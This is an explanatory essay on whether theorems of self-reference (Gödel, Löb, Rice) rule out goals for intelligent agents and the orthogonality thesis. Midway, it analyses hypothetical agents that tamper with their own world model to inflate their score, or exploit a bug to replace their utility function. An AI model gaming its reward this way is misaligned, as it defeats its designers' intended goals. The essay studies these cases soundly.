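# Do self-reference limits rule out any goals for a general intelligence?

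## The theorems, and what it means to rule out a goal

Self-reference limits are theorems of mathematical logic and computability theory about what certain systems cannot prove or decide concerning themselves. Kurt Gödel, Alfred Tarski, Alan Turing, Henry Gordon Rice and Martin Löb proved the best known of them between 1931 and 1955. The theorems are about axioms, proofs and programs, but some writers have since used them to argue about intelligent agents. An agent here is anything that chooses actions to bring about some outcomes rather than others, including people, programs and idealised reasoners. These writers argue, for instance, that no intelligent agent can know that its own reasoning is sound, or build a successor as capable as itself. If these arguments succeed, there are goals that no agent can have or pursue, however intelligent it is. That would count against the orthogonality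 thesis, which claims that more or less any level of intelligence could go together with more or less any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake.

Self-reference limits make some goals impossible to achieve. Suppose an agent's final goal is to write one program that takes any program and any input and reports correctly, after a finite time, whether the given program will ever stop on that input. Turing proved that no such program exists, so the agent will fail however intelligent it is.

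Other claimed limits go beyond what their proofs show. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, proves that no algorithm can decide, for every self-modifying program, whether a safety property will survive the program's next change to itself. The paper concludes that only a system that has stopped changing its behaviour can be certified as permanently safe. This doesn't follow, because ruling out one algorithm that works for every program doesn't rule out certifying a particular program. The paper grants that exhaustive search can settle the safety of one fixed, finite system. Stating the theorems with their hypotheses shows exactly where such an inference fails.

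### Diagonalization

The theorems share a technique, diagonalization: one builds an object that refers to itself, or to a list it would belong to, in such a way that it cannot match what the list or the system has to offer. Take a list f1, f2, f3, ... of functions on the whole numbers, all of them total, which means that each gives an answer for every number. Define a new function by g(n) = fn(n) + 1. Here is a list that begins with three simple functions:

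| | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| f1(n) = n | **1** | 2 | 3 |
| f2(n) = n² | 1 | **4** | 9 |
| f3(n) = 7 | 7 | 7 | **7** |
| g(n) | 2 | 5 | 8 |

The function g adds one to each value on the diagonal, so it differs from f1 at 1, from f2 at 2, and so on. If g were on the list, say as fk, then fk(k) would equal fk(k) + 1, which is impossible.

Now suppose a program can produce the list, so that given n it finds the nth function and runs it. Then g is computable too, because a program can find fn, run it on n and add 1. It follows that no program can list all the total computable procedures (programs that halt with an answer on every input) and nothing else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* applies the same argument to a narrower class, the primitive recursive functions, which are roughly those computable with loops whose length is known before they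 start. A program can list these, so g is computable but not primitive recursive.

If the list may include programs that run forever on some inputs, a computer can easily list all programs, since they are only texts. The function g built from that list is itself a program, so it has a number, j, and g(j) would have to equal g(j) + 1. This is not a contradiction, because program j never stops on input j and so neither side of the equation has a value. A computer's list of programs therefore cannot be complete if every program on it always halts.

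### What a formal system cannot prove

A formal system, T, is a fixed set of axioms and rules whose proofs a machine can check. The usual example is Peano arithmetic (PA), which has axioms for counting, addition, multiplication and mathematical induction. A system is consistent if it proves no contradiction, and sound if everything it proves is true. Gödel first gave every formula and every proof a code number, which turns facts about proofs into facts about numbers that arithmetic can express. For each sentence φ, there is then an arithmetical sentence, written □φ, which means that T proves φ.

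This coding lets us apply diagonalization to sentences. The diagonal lemma holds for any formal system T that contains Robinson arithmetic, a very weak system with seven axioms and no induction. For every formula A(x) with one free variable, we can mechanically construct a sentence D such that T proves D ↔ A(the number of D). So for any property of sentences that arithmetic can express, some sentence is provably equivalent to the statement that it itself has that property.

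The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* gives a short proof of the diagonal lemma. Let B(x) be the formula "A holds of the number of the sentence one gets by putting x into formula number x". Let k be the number of B(x), and let D be the sentence B(k). Then D is equivalent to the claim that A holds of the number of the sentence one gets by putting k into formula number k. Formula number k is B(x), so that sentence is B(k), which is D. D is therefore equivalent to the claim that A holds of D's number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* cautions that the lemma guarantees only that D and this claim have the same truth value, and that describing D as a sentence that talks about itself is a figure of speech.

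Gödel's first incompleteness theorem comes from applying the lemma to "is not provable in T", which gives a Gödel sentence G such that T proves G ↔ ¬□G. Suppose T proves G. A machine can check that proof, and T contains enough arithmetic to verify the check, so T also proves □G. By the equivalence, T then proves ¬G and is inconsistent. So if T is consistent, it does not prove G. To show that T does not prove ¬G either, Gödel needed slightly more than consistency. It is enough that T proves no false statement of the form "there is a number with such-and-such mechanically checkable property". J. Barkley Rosser removed this extra assumption in 1936 by using a different sentence. In its modern form, the theorem is that every consistent formal system containing Robinson arithmetic leaves some arithmetical sentence neither proved nor refuted.

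Some theories that do not meet the theorem's hypotheses are complete, including the theory of addition without multiplication and Tarski's theory of the real numbers with both operations. The theorem also shows only that a sentence is unprovable in a particular system. If T cannot prove a sentence, adding that sentence to T as an axiom gives a system that can. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Gödel stresses, the theorem therefore does not produce truths that are unprovable in an absolute sense.

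Let ⊥ stand for a plain falsehood such as 0 = 1, so that ¬□⊥ expresses the consistency of T. The second incompleteness theorem is that if T is a consistent formal system with slightly more arithmetic than the first theorem needs, and □ expresses provability in the normal way, then T does not prove ¬□⊥. In other words, no such system proves its own consistency. People may still have a convincing proof that the system is consistent. Gerhard Gentzen, for example, proved in 1936 that PA is consistent, using a form of induction over infinite ordinal numbers that PA does not contain. The theorem requires □ to express provability in the normal way because a system can prove its own "consistency" under the artificial notion of provability used in Rosser's trick, even though that notion agrees with the ordinary one on every sentence as long as the system is consistent.

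Tarski's theorem also follows from the diagonal lemma. Let T be a consistent formal system with enough arithmetic. Then no formula Tr(x) in the language of T lets T prove Tr(the number of A) ↔ A for every sentence A of that language. In plain words, the language of arithmetic has no predicate for its own truth. If it had one, applying the diagonal lemma to "is not true" would yield the liar sentence, which is equivalent to its own untruth, and T would prove a contradiction. A system therefore cannot express in a single sentence that everything it proves is true, which will matter below.

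### What a program cannot decide

Turing's theorem on the halting problem is about programs and needs no axioms. The theorem is that no total computable procedure can take the number of a program and an input and always answer correctly whether the program halts on that input. If there were such a procedure, we could write a program g that, given x, uses it to check whether program x halts on input x, then loops forever if the answer is yes and stops if the answer is no. The program g itself has some number j. If g halts on input j, the procedure's answer for g on j must have been no, and if g loops, the answer must have been yes, so the procedure is wrong in either case.

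Turing's theorem rules out a single procedure that correctly decides, for every program and input, whether the program halts. If a program does halt, one can still find this out by running it and waiting. For any single program and input, a trivial procedure gives the right answer, either the one that always prints "yes" or the one that always prints "no", though the theorem doesn't show which.

Rice's theorem extends this result from halting to almost any other question about a program's behaviour. It covers every property that depends only on what a program computes, not on how its text is written, provided that some programs have the property and some lack it. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on recursive functions joins "some have it" and "some lack it" with "or", which must be a slip, since every property meets at least one of those requirements.) For any such property,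 no computable procedure decides, for every program, whether the program has it. The proof shows that such a procedure would solve the halting problem. Suppose programs that never halt lack the property, and let a be a program that has it. For any program x, we can write a new program that first runs x on x's own number and then behaves exactly like a. The new program has the property exactly when x halts on its own number, so a procedure that decided the property would also decide halting. If programs that never halt do have the property, the same argument works for its negation.

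Gumbau Mezquita's theorem on self-modification correctly applies Rice's theorem to the property "safety survives the next change". But its corollary, that lasting certification is available only where the computed function eventually stops changing, fails for an example that meets all the theorem's conditions. Let "safe" mean that a program gives an answer on every input. Let the rule of self-modification look at the current program's output on input 0. If that output is an even number, the next version gives all the old answers plus 2; otherwise the next version never answers anything. This rule turns some safe programs into unsafe ones, and no algorithm can tell for every program whether safety will survive. Yet if the first program always outputs 0, the next version always outputs 2, the one after that always outputs 4, and so on. No two versions compute the same function, and a one-line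 induction proves that every version is safe. These programs are not general intelligences, but the corollary covers every sequence of programs, and the proof makes no use of generality.

Programs can also use self-reference. A programmer may write code as though the program will receive its own source text as an extra input, and Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that some program behaves this way without being given that text. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, for every partial computable function f(x, y) there is a program n whose output on y is f(n, y). If f(x, y) is x, the program prints its own code. The construction resembles the one behind the diagonal lemma, and an English instruction can illustrate it: print the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks: "print the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks:". Following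 the instruction produces a copy of it. So there is no paradox in an agent being able to inspect its own complete code, and an argument that treats self-description as impossible in principle fails.

### Löb's theorem

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI safety, starts *(The Cartoon Guide to) Löb's Theorem* (2020) from the question of why anybody trusts PA. He explains that people trust it because whatever it has proved so far has turned out to be true. Evidence from experience is sometimes misleading, so it would be more reassuring if PA proved its own soundness. By Tarski's theorem, however, no single sentence of PA can express that PA is sound. For a theory T such as PA, we can instead write down the soundness schema, the collection of all statements □φ → φ ("if T proves φ, then φ"), one for each sentence φ. Löb's theorem determines exactly which of these statements T can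 prove.

The intuition comes from a familiar puzzle about the sentence "If this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists." Suppose the sentence is true. Then what it states holds, and since we have supposed it is true, Santa Claus exists. We have now shown that if the sentence is true, Santa Claus exists. This is what the sentence states, so the sentence is true, and therefore Santa Claus exists. The same reasoning would prove any claim we put in place of "Santa Claus exists."

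Arithmetic escapes the puzzle because it has no predicate for its own truth. It does have one for provability, however, and so the diagonal lemma supplies a sentence L for which T proves L ↔ (□L → φ): "if L is provable, then φ". Löb's theorem is what remains of the Santa Claus argument after this substitution. The hypotheses are that T is a formal system with enough arithmetic and that □ meets three conditions, all of which hold for the ordinary notion of provability in PA:

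- If T proves φ, then T proves □φ.
- T proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ), so that provability carries over from premises to conclusion.
- T proves □φ → □□φ, which is the first condition in a form that T can itself prove.

The theorem is that if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ. To prove this, assume that T proves □φ → φ. Each of the following lines is then a theorem of T.

1. L ↔ (□L → φ), by the diagonal lemma.
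2. □(L → (□L → φ)), because T proves the left-to-right half of line 1, and whatever T proves it also proves to be provable.
3. □L → □(□L → φ), from line 2, by carrying provability over.
4. □L → (□□L → □φ), from line 3, by carrying provability over once more.
5. □L → □□L, by the last of the three conditions.
6. □L → □φ, from lines 4 and 5.
7. □φ → φ, by assumption.
8. □L → φ, from lines 6 and 7.
9. L, from line 8 and the right-to-left half of line 1.
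10. □L, because T has just proved L.
11. φ, from lines 8 and 10.

Lines 1 to 6 hold for any φ. The proof uses the assumption only at line 7, to derive φ from "φ is provable" in T. The Santa Claus argument needs no extra assumption for the corresponding step, because what a sentence states follows from its truth. In T, the step requires the theorem "if φ is provable, then φ", and T proves that theorem only if it also proves φ.

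So T proves an instance of the soundness schema only for a sentence that T itself proves. PA proves "if PA proves 2 + 2 = 4, then 2 + 2 = 4" because it proves 2 + 2 = 4. Goodstein's theorem states that every sequence of whole numbers built by a certain simple rule eventually reaches 0. The theorem is true, but Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that PA does not prove it. By Löb's theorem, PA does not prove "if PA proves Goodstein's theorem, then Goodstein's theorem holds" either.

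The second incompleteness theorem follows from Löb's theorem when φ is the falsehood ⊥. The statement that T is consistent, ¬□⊥, is logically equivalent to □⊥ → ⊥. If T proves this, then by Löb's theorem T also proves ⊥, so T is inconsistent. Hence no consistent T proves its own consistency.

Löb's theorem, a 1955 result about arithmetic, comes up often in AI research. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with the safety of advanced AI, published an introduction by Patrick LaVictoire to explain why. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), the theorem shows in its simplest form the self-reference that arises "when an algorithm considers its own output as part of the universe". A program that reasons about a world containing itself or copies of itself has to reason about its own proofs. One result is the Löbian obstacle, which is that an agent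 acting only on proofs cannot prove that an equally strong successor's reasoning is sound.

### Five senses of an impossible goal

These theorems concern only proof and computation, so any conclusion about goals needs further premises. Which premises it needs depends on what "impossible" means. The word could mean at least five things: the agent cannot hold the goal, cannot act on it, cannot achieve it, cannot prove in advance that it will achieve it, or cannot keep it as the agent changes.

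An agent cannot hold a goal if nothing about the agent could count as wanting that outcome. Tarski's theorem perhaps comes closest to ruling out a goal in this sense. If an agent's goals must all be formulas in the language of arithmetic, it cannot have the goal of printing only true sentences of that language, because no formula in the language defines the set of its true sentences. But restricting goals to such formulas is a strong extra assumption. A richer language can define truth for arithmetic, and people, whose goals are not formulas of arithmetic, regularly want to state only truths about numbers.

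An agent can hold a goal without being able to act on it. Suppose an agent has an ordinary goal but follows a strict rule that it must do nothing until it has proved, in T, every instance of the soundness schema for T. If T is consistent, the theorem shows that the agent can never complete this proof. The agent therefore never acts, because of its rule rather than its goal.

An unachievable goal may be easy to hold and act on. In 1900 David Hilbert asked for a method to decide whether any given Diophantine equation, a polynomial equation to be solved in whole numbers, has a solution. Mathematicians worked on the problem for decades. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich, building on work by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson, completed a proof that no such method exists. Anyone who had set out to find the method had a real goal and could organise years of work around it, even though nobody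 can achieve it.

Being unable to prove success in advance is a much weaker limit than being unable to succeed. Suppose an agent that reasons only in PA builds a machine to compute Goodstein sequences, and wants the machine to reach 0 from any number a user enters. Leaving aside limits of time and memory, it always will. PA can prove this for each particular starting number, since the finished calculation is itself a proof. But PA does not prove the general statement, which is Goodstein's theorem, so the agent could not have proved beforehand that it would achieve its goal.

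Finally, an agent may lose a goal when it rewrites its own program or hands its work to a successor. Lacking a proof that it will keep the goal does not mean that it will lose it. Gumbau Mezquita's impossibility claim is about certificates, so it belongs with the claims about advance proofs. Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges that self-modifying systems do not necessarily become unsafe.

Many of the arguments that run from a theorem to an impossible goal have roughly this structure:

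1. No total computable procedure does X correctly on every input.
2. An agent with goal G would have to do X correctly on every input.
3. Every agent is a computable procedure.
4. Therefore no agent can have goal G.

Premise 1 is the theorem, and premise 3 is widely granted, at least for machines. The argument therefore depends mainly on premise 2, which often goes unstated and can be true or false depending on what "have" means. For the agent that wants to solve the halting problem, premise 2 is true if "have" means achieve and false if it means want. For the engineer who wants her own system to stay safe, it is false in every sense, because she only has to be right about one system. Arguments from Gödel's and Löb's theorems have a similar gap. The theorem is that T does not prove a certain sentence, and the extra premise is that the agent may believe, or act on, only what T proves.

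### The test by human counterexample

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff give a quick test for arguments of this kind in a footnote to *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), a paper on agents that build successors like themselves. If human beings are computable, meaning that some program could in principle reproduce what they do, then a limit on all computable agents also applies to people. A person who holds the goal or performs the action that the argument declares impossible is therefore a counterexample, and the argument must contain a mistake. Whatever people do to get round the obstacle would also be a computation, so it could be carried over to another agent.

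Some opponents of the view that people are computable appeal to the same theorems. The philosopher J. R. Lucas, in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose, from 1989 onwards, argued that the human mind is not a machine because people can see the truth of any consistent machine's Gödel sentence, which the machine cannot prove. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Gödel reports a wide consensus that this argument fails. Gödel's reasoning establishes only that if a system T is consistent, then its Gödel sentence G is true, and T can prove that too. To get further, a person would have to see whether any given formal system is consistent, which people plainly cannot do. Paul Benacerraf concluded more modestly in 1967 that, for all the theorems show, a person may be a Turing machine that cannot find out which machine it is. Gödel's theorems therefore give no reason to exempt people from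 limits on computable agents.

The test works only if the person does exactly what the argument rules out. Programmers can often see at a glance that a loop will never end, but this is no counterexample to Turing's theorem, since nobody gives the right answer for every program. Their success does refute the much stronger claim that no agent can ever know whether a program will halt.

Even a true human counterexample is limited evidence, because people may be inconsistent or overconfident. Gödel's theorems restrict consistent systems, and an inconsistent one proves everything, including its own consistency. If human reasoning can endorse itself only because it contains a contradiction, nobody should want to copy the method. Overconfidence is a separate problem. A mathematician who declares that all her methods of proof are sound has shown that an agent can hold this belief and act on it, but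 not that the belief is true or that she could prove it. The test is therefore strongest against the claim that no agent can hold a goal or act on it. Refuting the claim that no agent can achieve the goal requires a person who has achieved it, and refuting the claim that no agent can prove its success in advance requires the proof.

A counterexample also doesn't show how to do what it proves possible. People recognised faces and understood speech long before anyone could write a program that did either, and knowing that both were possible gave programmers very little idea how to begin.

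## Goals that refer to the agent's own mind

Even defenders of the orthogonality thesis allow exceptions, and most of the ones they name are goals about the agent's own mind. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) formulated the thesis for intelligence in a narrow sense, meaning skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. In his view, a mind could have a great deal of this skill and use it only to count the grains of sand on Boracay.

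Bostrom adds three caveats, which he considers weak. A very simple mind may lack the memory for a complicated goal. A mind also has a goal only if the goal guides its decisions, which may take some processing power and perhaps some intelligence. Finally, some combinations of goal and intelligence may not last long in a mind that can modify itself. Bostrom's example is an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid, which might soon make itself stupid.

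The writer Lincoln Cannon (2012), in *How strong are constraints on intelligent purpose?*, objects that these constraints look strong, because innumerable goals are too complicated for any given simple agent and innumerable goals undermine the agent that pursues them. Both claims are true, but they do little to weaken the thesis. The limit on simple agents leaves open whether high intelligence excludes any goals, which is what people mostly disagree about. Goals that undermine the agent may not last, but the thesis is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals can exist. An agent that wanted to make itself stupid, and did, was an intelligent agent with that goal until it succeeded.

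In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong defends the thesis but writes that it is false if taken literally. His restricted version is that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, as long as the goal is of feasible complexity and does not refer intrinsically to the agent's intelligence. Complexity matters because an agent that needs twenty years to check what its goal is cannot function. Goals that refer to intelligence include wanting to be much less efficient or, as Armstrong put it in the paper's earlier online version, "I want to be an idiot!" He doubts that an agent with this goal would stay intelligent for long, or could have become intelligent in the first place. However, a designer might build the intelligence first and add the goal last. The restricted version also leaves out harmless goals, such as wanting to become more intelligent, which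 an intelligent agent can obviously have.

Arbital, a website that explained ideas in AI alignment, set a different limit. Its *Orthogonality Thesis* holds that agents are as tractable as their goals. If aliens offered a person a fortune for every paperclip, the person would have no special difficulty working out how to make a lot of them, so an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake could do it at least as well. If the aliens instead asked for a number of apples on a table that is both even and odd, nobody could earn the money. An agent with that goal would fail too, but only because the goal is contradictory. Arbital makes an exception for goals that prescribe how the agent must think, such as making paperclips for some ultimate reason other than valuing paperclips.

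### Proving the Gödel sentence of a stronger self

Armstrong's main mathematical example of an exception is an agent that wants to prove the Gödel sentence of a more intelligent version of itself. He gives no derivation, but one follows from the first incompleteness theorem. Let T0, T1, T2, ... be the formal systems in which the agent reasons as it becomes more intelligent. Assume that each contains PA, is consistent, and proves everything the previous one proves. Let Gn be the Gödel sentence of Tn. At stage 0, the agent wants to prove G1.

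By the theorem, T1 does not prove G1. T1 proves everything T0 proves, so T0 does not prove G1 either. The same reasoning applies at every stage, so the agent cannot prove the Gödel sentence of its current system or of any later system.

A later system may prove the Gödel sentence of an earlier one. Suppose T2 consists of T1 plus the axiom that T1 is consistent, and let G1 be T1's Gödel sentence. T1 already proves "if T1 is consistent, then G1", so T2 proves G1. But a stronger system does not always prove the earlier one's Gödel sentence. PA does not prove its own Gödel sentence, so adding the negation of that sentence to PA gives a consistent system. An agent that adopted this false axiom could never prove PA's Gödel sentence without contradicting itself.

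Whether the agent can achieve its goal therefore depends on what "the being I would be if I were more intelligent" refers to. If the phrase permanently refers to the agent at stage 1, the agent can succeed by reaching stage 2. If it always refers to the agent's next stage, then at stage 2 the agent wants to prove G3, and it never succeeds. Joining all the stages together doesn't help. If a program generates the sequence, and each system includes an axiom stating that the one before is consistent, then the combined system proves every Gn. But it is also a consistent formal system, with a Gödel sentence of its own. (The goal is interesting only if "prove" means prove from axioms the agent already accepts. Otherwise the agent could add G1 as an axiom and finish at once.)

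An agent at any level of intelligence can still hold this goal, and can act on it by studying logic and looking for stronger axioms that it has reason to believe. Armstrong notes in a footnote that even logically impossible goals can exist. His example is disproving modus ponens (the rule that lets us infer B from A and "if A then B") within classical logic. By that standard, the Gödel-sentence goal is no exception to the thesis.

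Another of Armstrong's footnotes may explain why he lists it as one. In it, he uses an informal test: an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. No agent reaches an unachievable outcome, so the test could never detect an unachievable goal. But the test is too narrow, because it also implies that nobody ever had the goal of finding the method Hilbert sought for Diophantine equations.

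Arbital's comparison with paid work supports the same conclusion. If the aliens pay someone else to prove the agent's G1, that person may succeed easily, because the proof only requires an axiom from which the consistency of T1 follows. A very simple program with that axiom could print the proof, so the agent at stage 1 lacks an axiom, not intelligence. If the aliens instead pay a person to prove the Gödel sentence of that person's own stronger self, the person faces the same obstacle as the agent, so wanting the result for its own sake makes it no harder to get than wanting it for money.

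### Must an agent's values protect its world model?

The exceptions would be much broader if every goal about the physical world turned out to involve the agent's own mind. A critic of the orthogonality thesis could argue for this as follows:

1. An agent that acts on the physical world is itself part of that world. In other words, it is an embedded agent.
2. To act well, it needs a model of the world. A powerful agent affects the world too much to be left out, so the model must include the agent, and therefore the model itself.
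3. The agent contains two processes with different targets. One adjusts the model to fit the world, and the other searches for actions that will make the world score highly by the agent's values.
4. The search can get a high score by tampering with the model, so that it shows the kind of world the agent values. The model can also reduce its errors by misleading the search into actions that make its predictions come true.
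5. To prevent this, the agent's values must include keeping the model intact.
6. Therefore a powerful agent cannot have just any values concerning the physical world.

The first three steps raise no difficulty of principle, since Kleene's recursion theorem already allows a program to refer to itself.

Step 4 confuses a high score with the outcome that the score is meant to measure. Suppose an agent values the number of paperclips that exist, and must choose between a plan that produces 1,000 paperclips and a plan that produces none but alters its model to show a billion. The agent evaluates both plans with its current model, which correctly predicts how many paperclips each would produce, so it chooses the first. If the agent instead values the number its model shows, it will choose to tamper, and it will get what it wants. If the designer intended something else, the designer was mistaken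 about which goal the agent has. The model will mislead the search only if something in the design selects predictions for their effects on the world. A designer can avoid that, and one faulty design would not show that every design is faulty.

The move from step 5 to step 6 has a separate problem. An agent may need to protect its model without valuing the model for its own sake. A driver needs a clean windscreen too, but that doesn't limit where the driver can want to go. Bostrom's companion thesis, instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same means, usually including accurate information, because those means are useful for almost any goal. Arbital similarly notes that an agent could do science well without valuing science, provided that it understood how the results would help it make paperclips.

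The orthogonality thesis requires only that some possible agent combines a given level of intelligence with a given goal, so it could hold even if many designs restricted an agent's values. Arbital gives the example of AIXI-tl, a theoretical agent that can care only about functions of its own sensory data, such as a reward signal. Other agents need not share this limit.

The argument supports only a narrow exception. An agent whose final goal was to be wrong about everything would have to ruin its own model, so it would become less capable as it succeeded. This is a variant of Bostrom's example of a mind that wants to be stupid.

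*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) raises a different objection, which doesn't involve self-reference. It argues that intelligence can't be separated from values, because perception, learning and reasoning evolved to serve survival, and what an organism learns therefore depends on what it needs. This may well describe how animals became intelligent. But an agent that wanted only paperclips would also have reason to learn what it needed to know to make them, and the history of animal minds doesn't show that such an agent is impossible.

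### Keeping a goal without valuing its preservation

An agent that can rewrite itself might damage its values even if it leaves its model alone. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) studies agents that choose, along with each action, the utility function they will use next. A utility function gives every outcome a number for how much the agent values it. In one example, an agent plays chess through a text interface and receives rewards for winning. It finds a bug that lets it type a command replacing its utility function with one that always returns 1, the highest possible value.

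Whether the agent types the command depends on how it evaluates the future. Suppose each later move counts for nine tenths as much as the one before, so that a steady utility of u per move has a total value of 10u. By its original utility function, the agent expects 0.6 per move if it keeps trying to win, and 0.1 if it stops caring about chess. Counting from the next move on, the two options then have these values:

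| How the agent evaluates the future | Keep the utility function | Replace it |
|---|---|---|
| By whatever utility function it will have at the time | 6 | 10 |
| By its current function, ignoring how the change would affect its later choices | 6 | 6 |
| By its current function, foreseeing how the change would affect its later choices | 6 | 1 |

Everitt and colleagues call these agents hedonistic, ignorant and realistic. The hedonistic agent types the command. The ignorant agent is indifferent to the command, so it might ruin itself by accident. The realistic agent refuses because typing it would make its future self win fewer games. A policy is a rule that selects an action for every possible history. By the main theorem, if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, its later actions remain optimal by its original utility function, however it modifies itself.

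This bears on step 5 of the argument about world models. The realistic agent's utility function concerns only chess. The agent preserves that function even though it doesn't refer to the agent's mind or penalize self-modification.

The model also contains a self-reference limit. Since an action includes the choice of the next policy, and a policy assigns an action to every history of earlier actions, there are more policies than an agent could have as options. The proof is Georg Cantor's diagonal argument that a set always has more subsets than members. Everitt and colleagues therefore let the agent choose only among policies that have names, and not every policy can have one. But they also prove that an optimal policy exists and that one can assume it has a name, so the restriction doesn't prevent the agent from choosing an optimal policy.

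The theorem rests on strong assumptions. One is that the agent knows how each modification would change its later behaviour. The Löbian obstacle makes this hard to know for an agent that acts only on proofs, which is why research on tiling exists, but the difficulty comes from how the agent reasons, not from what it wants. The theorem also allows the agent to alter the chess program so that it gives rewards without any wins, since this changes what the agent observes and not its utility function. The most important limit here is that the model's utility functions ignore self-modifications, so the theorem does not apply to an agent that wants to be stupid or to one that wants to become an agent motivated by compassion. Bostrom gives the second desire as an example of a reason to change one's own final goals.

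### Desires about their own satisfaction

An agent can at least hold the goals discussed so far. In *Preferentism and the Paradox of Desire*, Skow (2009) draws on the philosopher Chris Heathwood to discuss a desire that nobody can have. Suppose a person desires that this very desire not be satisfied. If it is satisfied, then the person has what they want, which is for it not to be satisfied. If it is not satisfied, then the person again has what they want, so it is satisfied. Assuming that someone has this desire leads to a contradiction, so Skow concludes that nobody has it.

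Skow also offers an explanation, based on an account of desire in which wanting something means being disposed to do whatever one believes would bring about certain possible worlds rather than others. A desire then divides possible worlds into wanted and unwanted ones. No such division fits the paradoxical desire, because a world would be wanted if and only if it was unwanted. Someone might still say, and even believe, that he has the desire, perhaps because he paid a hypnotist to implant it.

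A programmer who tried to build the desire into a machine would run into the same problem. The recursion theorem allows a program to refer to itself, so the programmer could write a scoring program that gives an outcome 1 if its own score for that outcome is 0, and 0 if its own score is 1. The machine can exist, but it runs forever without ranking one outcome above another, because the program has to find its own score for an outcome before it can give one.

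This is a real limit on goals, and a close relative of the liar sentence. It has nothing to do with intelligence, however, since the contradiction excludes the desire from stupid minds as well as clever ones. It also doesn't extend to every impossible goal. There is nothing paradoxical about wanting an even and odd number of apples, because one can consistently say that no possible world contains what the agent wants. (The account that sorts possible worlds does have trouble with such goals. No possible world contains a proof of G1 in T1 either, so the account treats the apple goal and the Gödel-sentence goal as the same desire, although only one of them would lead an agent to study logic.)

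A related paradox depends on an extra premise, the theory that a person's welfare at a given time is the total strength of his satisfied desires minus the total strength of his frustrated ones. Heathwood (2005) defends this theory in *Defective Desires* and describes a person who feels so guilty about past crimes that he wants to be badly off. Suppose that this desire has a strength of 10, and that his other desires are frustrated and have a total strength of 6. If his desire to be badly off is satisfied, his welfare is 10 − 6 = 4, so he is not badly off and the desire is not satisfied. If it is frustrated, his welfare is −10 − 6 = −16, so he is badly off and the desire is satisfied.

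One could again reply that nobody can have the desire, but Skow finds this hard to believe of a man who sits in a bar, full of self-loathing, and sincerely wants his life to go badly. The theory also leads to the same kind of contradiction if A's only desire is that B be well off and B's only desire is that A be badly off, although neither desire is about the person who has it. Skow therefore keeps the desires and changes the theory of welfare, so that satisfaction comes in degrees. Logic alone does not exclude the desire of the man in the bar, so this human counterexample casts doubt on the theory of welfare.

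### People who aim at states of their own minds

Intelligent agents can have and achieve goals that refer to their own knowledge and intelligence. Some readers avoid finding out how a novel ends, some people at risk of Huntington's disease decline the genetic test, and others drink to stop thinking for an evening. Bostrom observes that people may value some ignorance for its own sake, as well as to save resources or for strategic reasons. These people remain intelligent because their wishes are narrow or temporary, or because they cannot permanently alter their brains. Their cases don't show that a mind with an overriding and permanent desire to be stupid would stay intelligent.

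People also change their final goals on purpose. In another of Bostrom's examples, somebody who doesn't particularly like children decides to have one, expecting to come to value the child for its own sake. That person may already want to become someone who cares about another person in this way, and the theorem about realistic agents does not cover that desire.

People do fail at some goals about their own minds. In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) imagines that a billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will check your intention, and if you have it, the money will be in your account by morning. You need not drink the toxin, and you may change your mind once you have been paid. The contract forbids tricks such as hiring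 a hypnotist, forgetting the relevant facts or arranging a penalty for not drinking.

Earning the money is harder than it looks, because you know that by tomorrow afternoon you will have a good reason not to drink and no reason to drink. If you plan to change your mind, you do not intend to drink. Your excellent reason to intend to drink the toxin is not a reason to drink it. Kavka concludes that reasons for action limit what we can intend, much as evidence limits what we can believe. David Gauthier and Edward McClennen, among others, have tried to connect the rationality of forming an intention with the rationality of carrying it out. Mele's *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle* (1996) criticises both Gauthier's and McClennen's responses.

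The obstacle in Kavka's puzzle is that you can foresee having no reason to drink the toxin. This has little to do with Gödel, since the argument doesn't use diagonalization or apply to every possible agent. Kavka notes that someone who takes pride in never breaking a promise to herself could win the money. A machine might win it by adopting the final goal of honouring its earlier commitments, then letting the billionaire inspect its code. Bostrom lists this sort of verifiable commitment among the reasons an agent might change its final goals. By contrast, no change of character or final goals would let a consistent formal system with enough arithmetic prove its own Gödel sentence.

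The social theorist Jon Elster described a wider class of such goals in *Sour Grapes* (1983). He called them "states that are essentially by-products" because they come about only as side effects of actions taken for other reasons. Trying hard to fall asleep keeps a person awake. Someone who tries to behave spontaneously watches his own behaviour and becomes stiff, and someone who tries to forget an insult has to keep it in mind. People hold all these goals and act on them, but pursuing them directly makes them harder to achieve.

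In most of these cases the obstacle is psychological, and an indirect method can overcome it. A sleeping pill still works when an insomniac takes it in order to sleep, and a demanding job may make someone forget an insult. In other cases the goal contradicts itself, such as deliberately doing something with no purpose at all. That obstacle is closer to a logical one, but the goal is more like having an even and odd number of apples than like a Gödel sentence, which does not contradict itself and which a stronger system can often prove.

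## Knowing that one's own reasoning is sound

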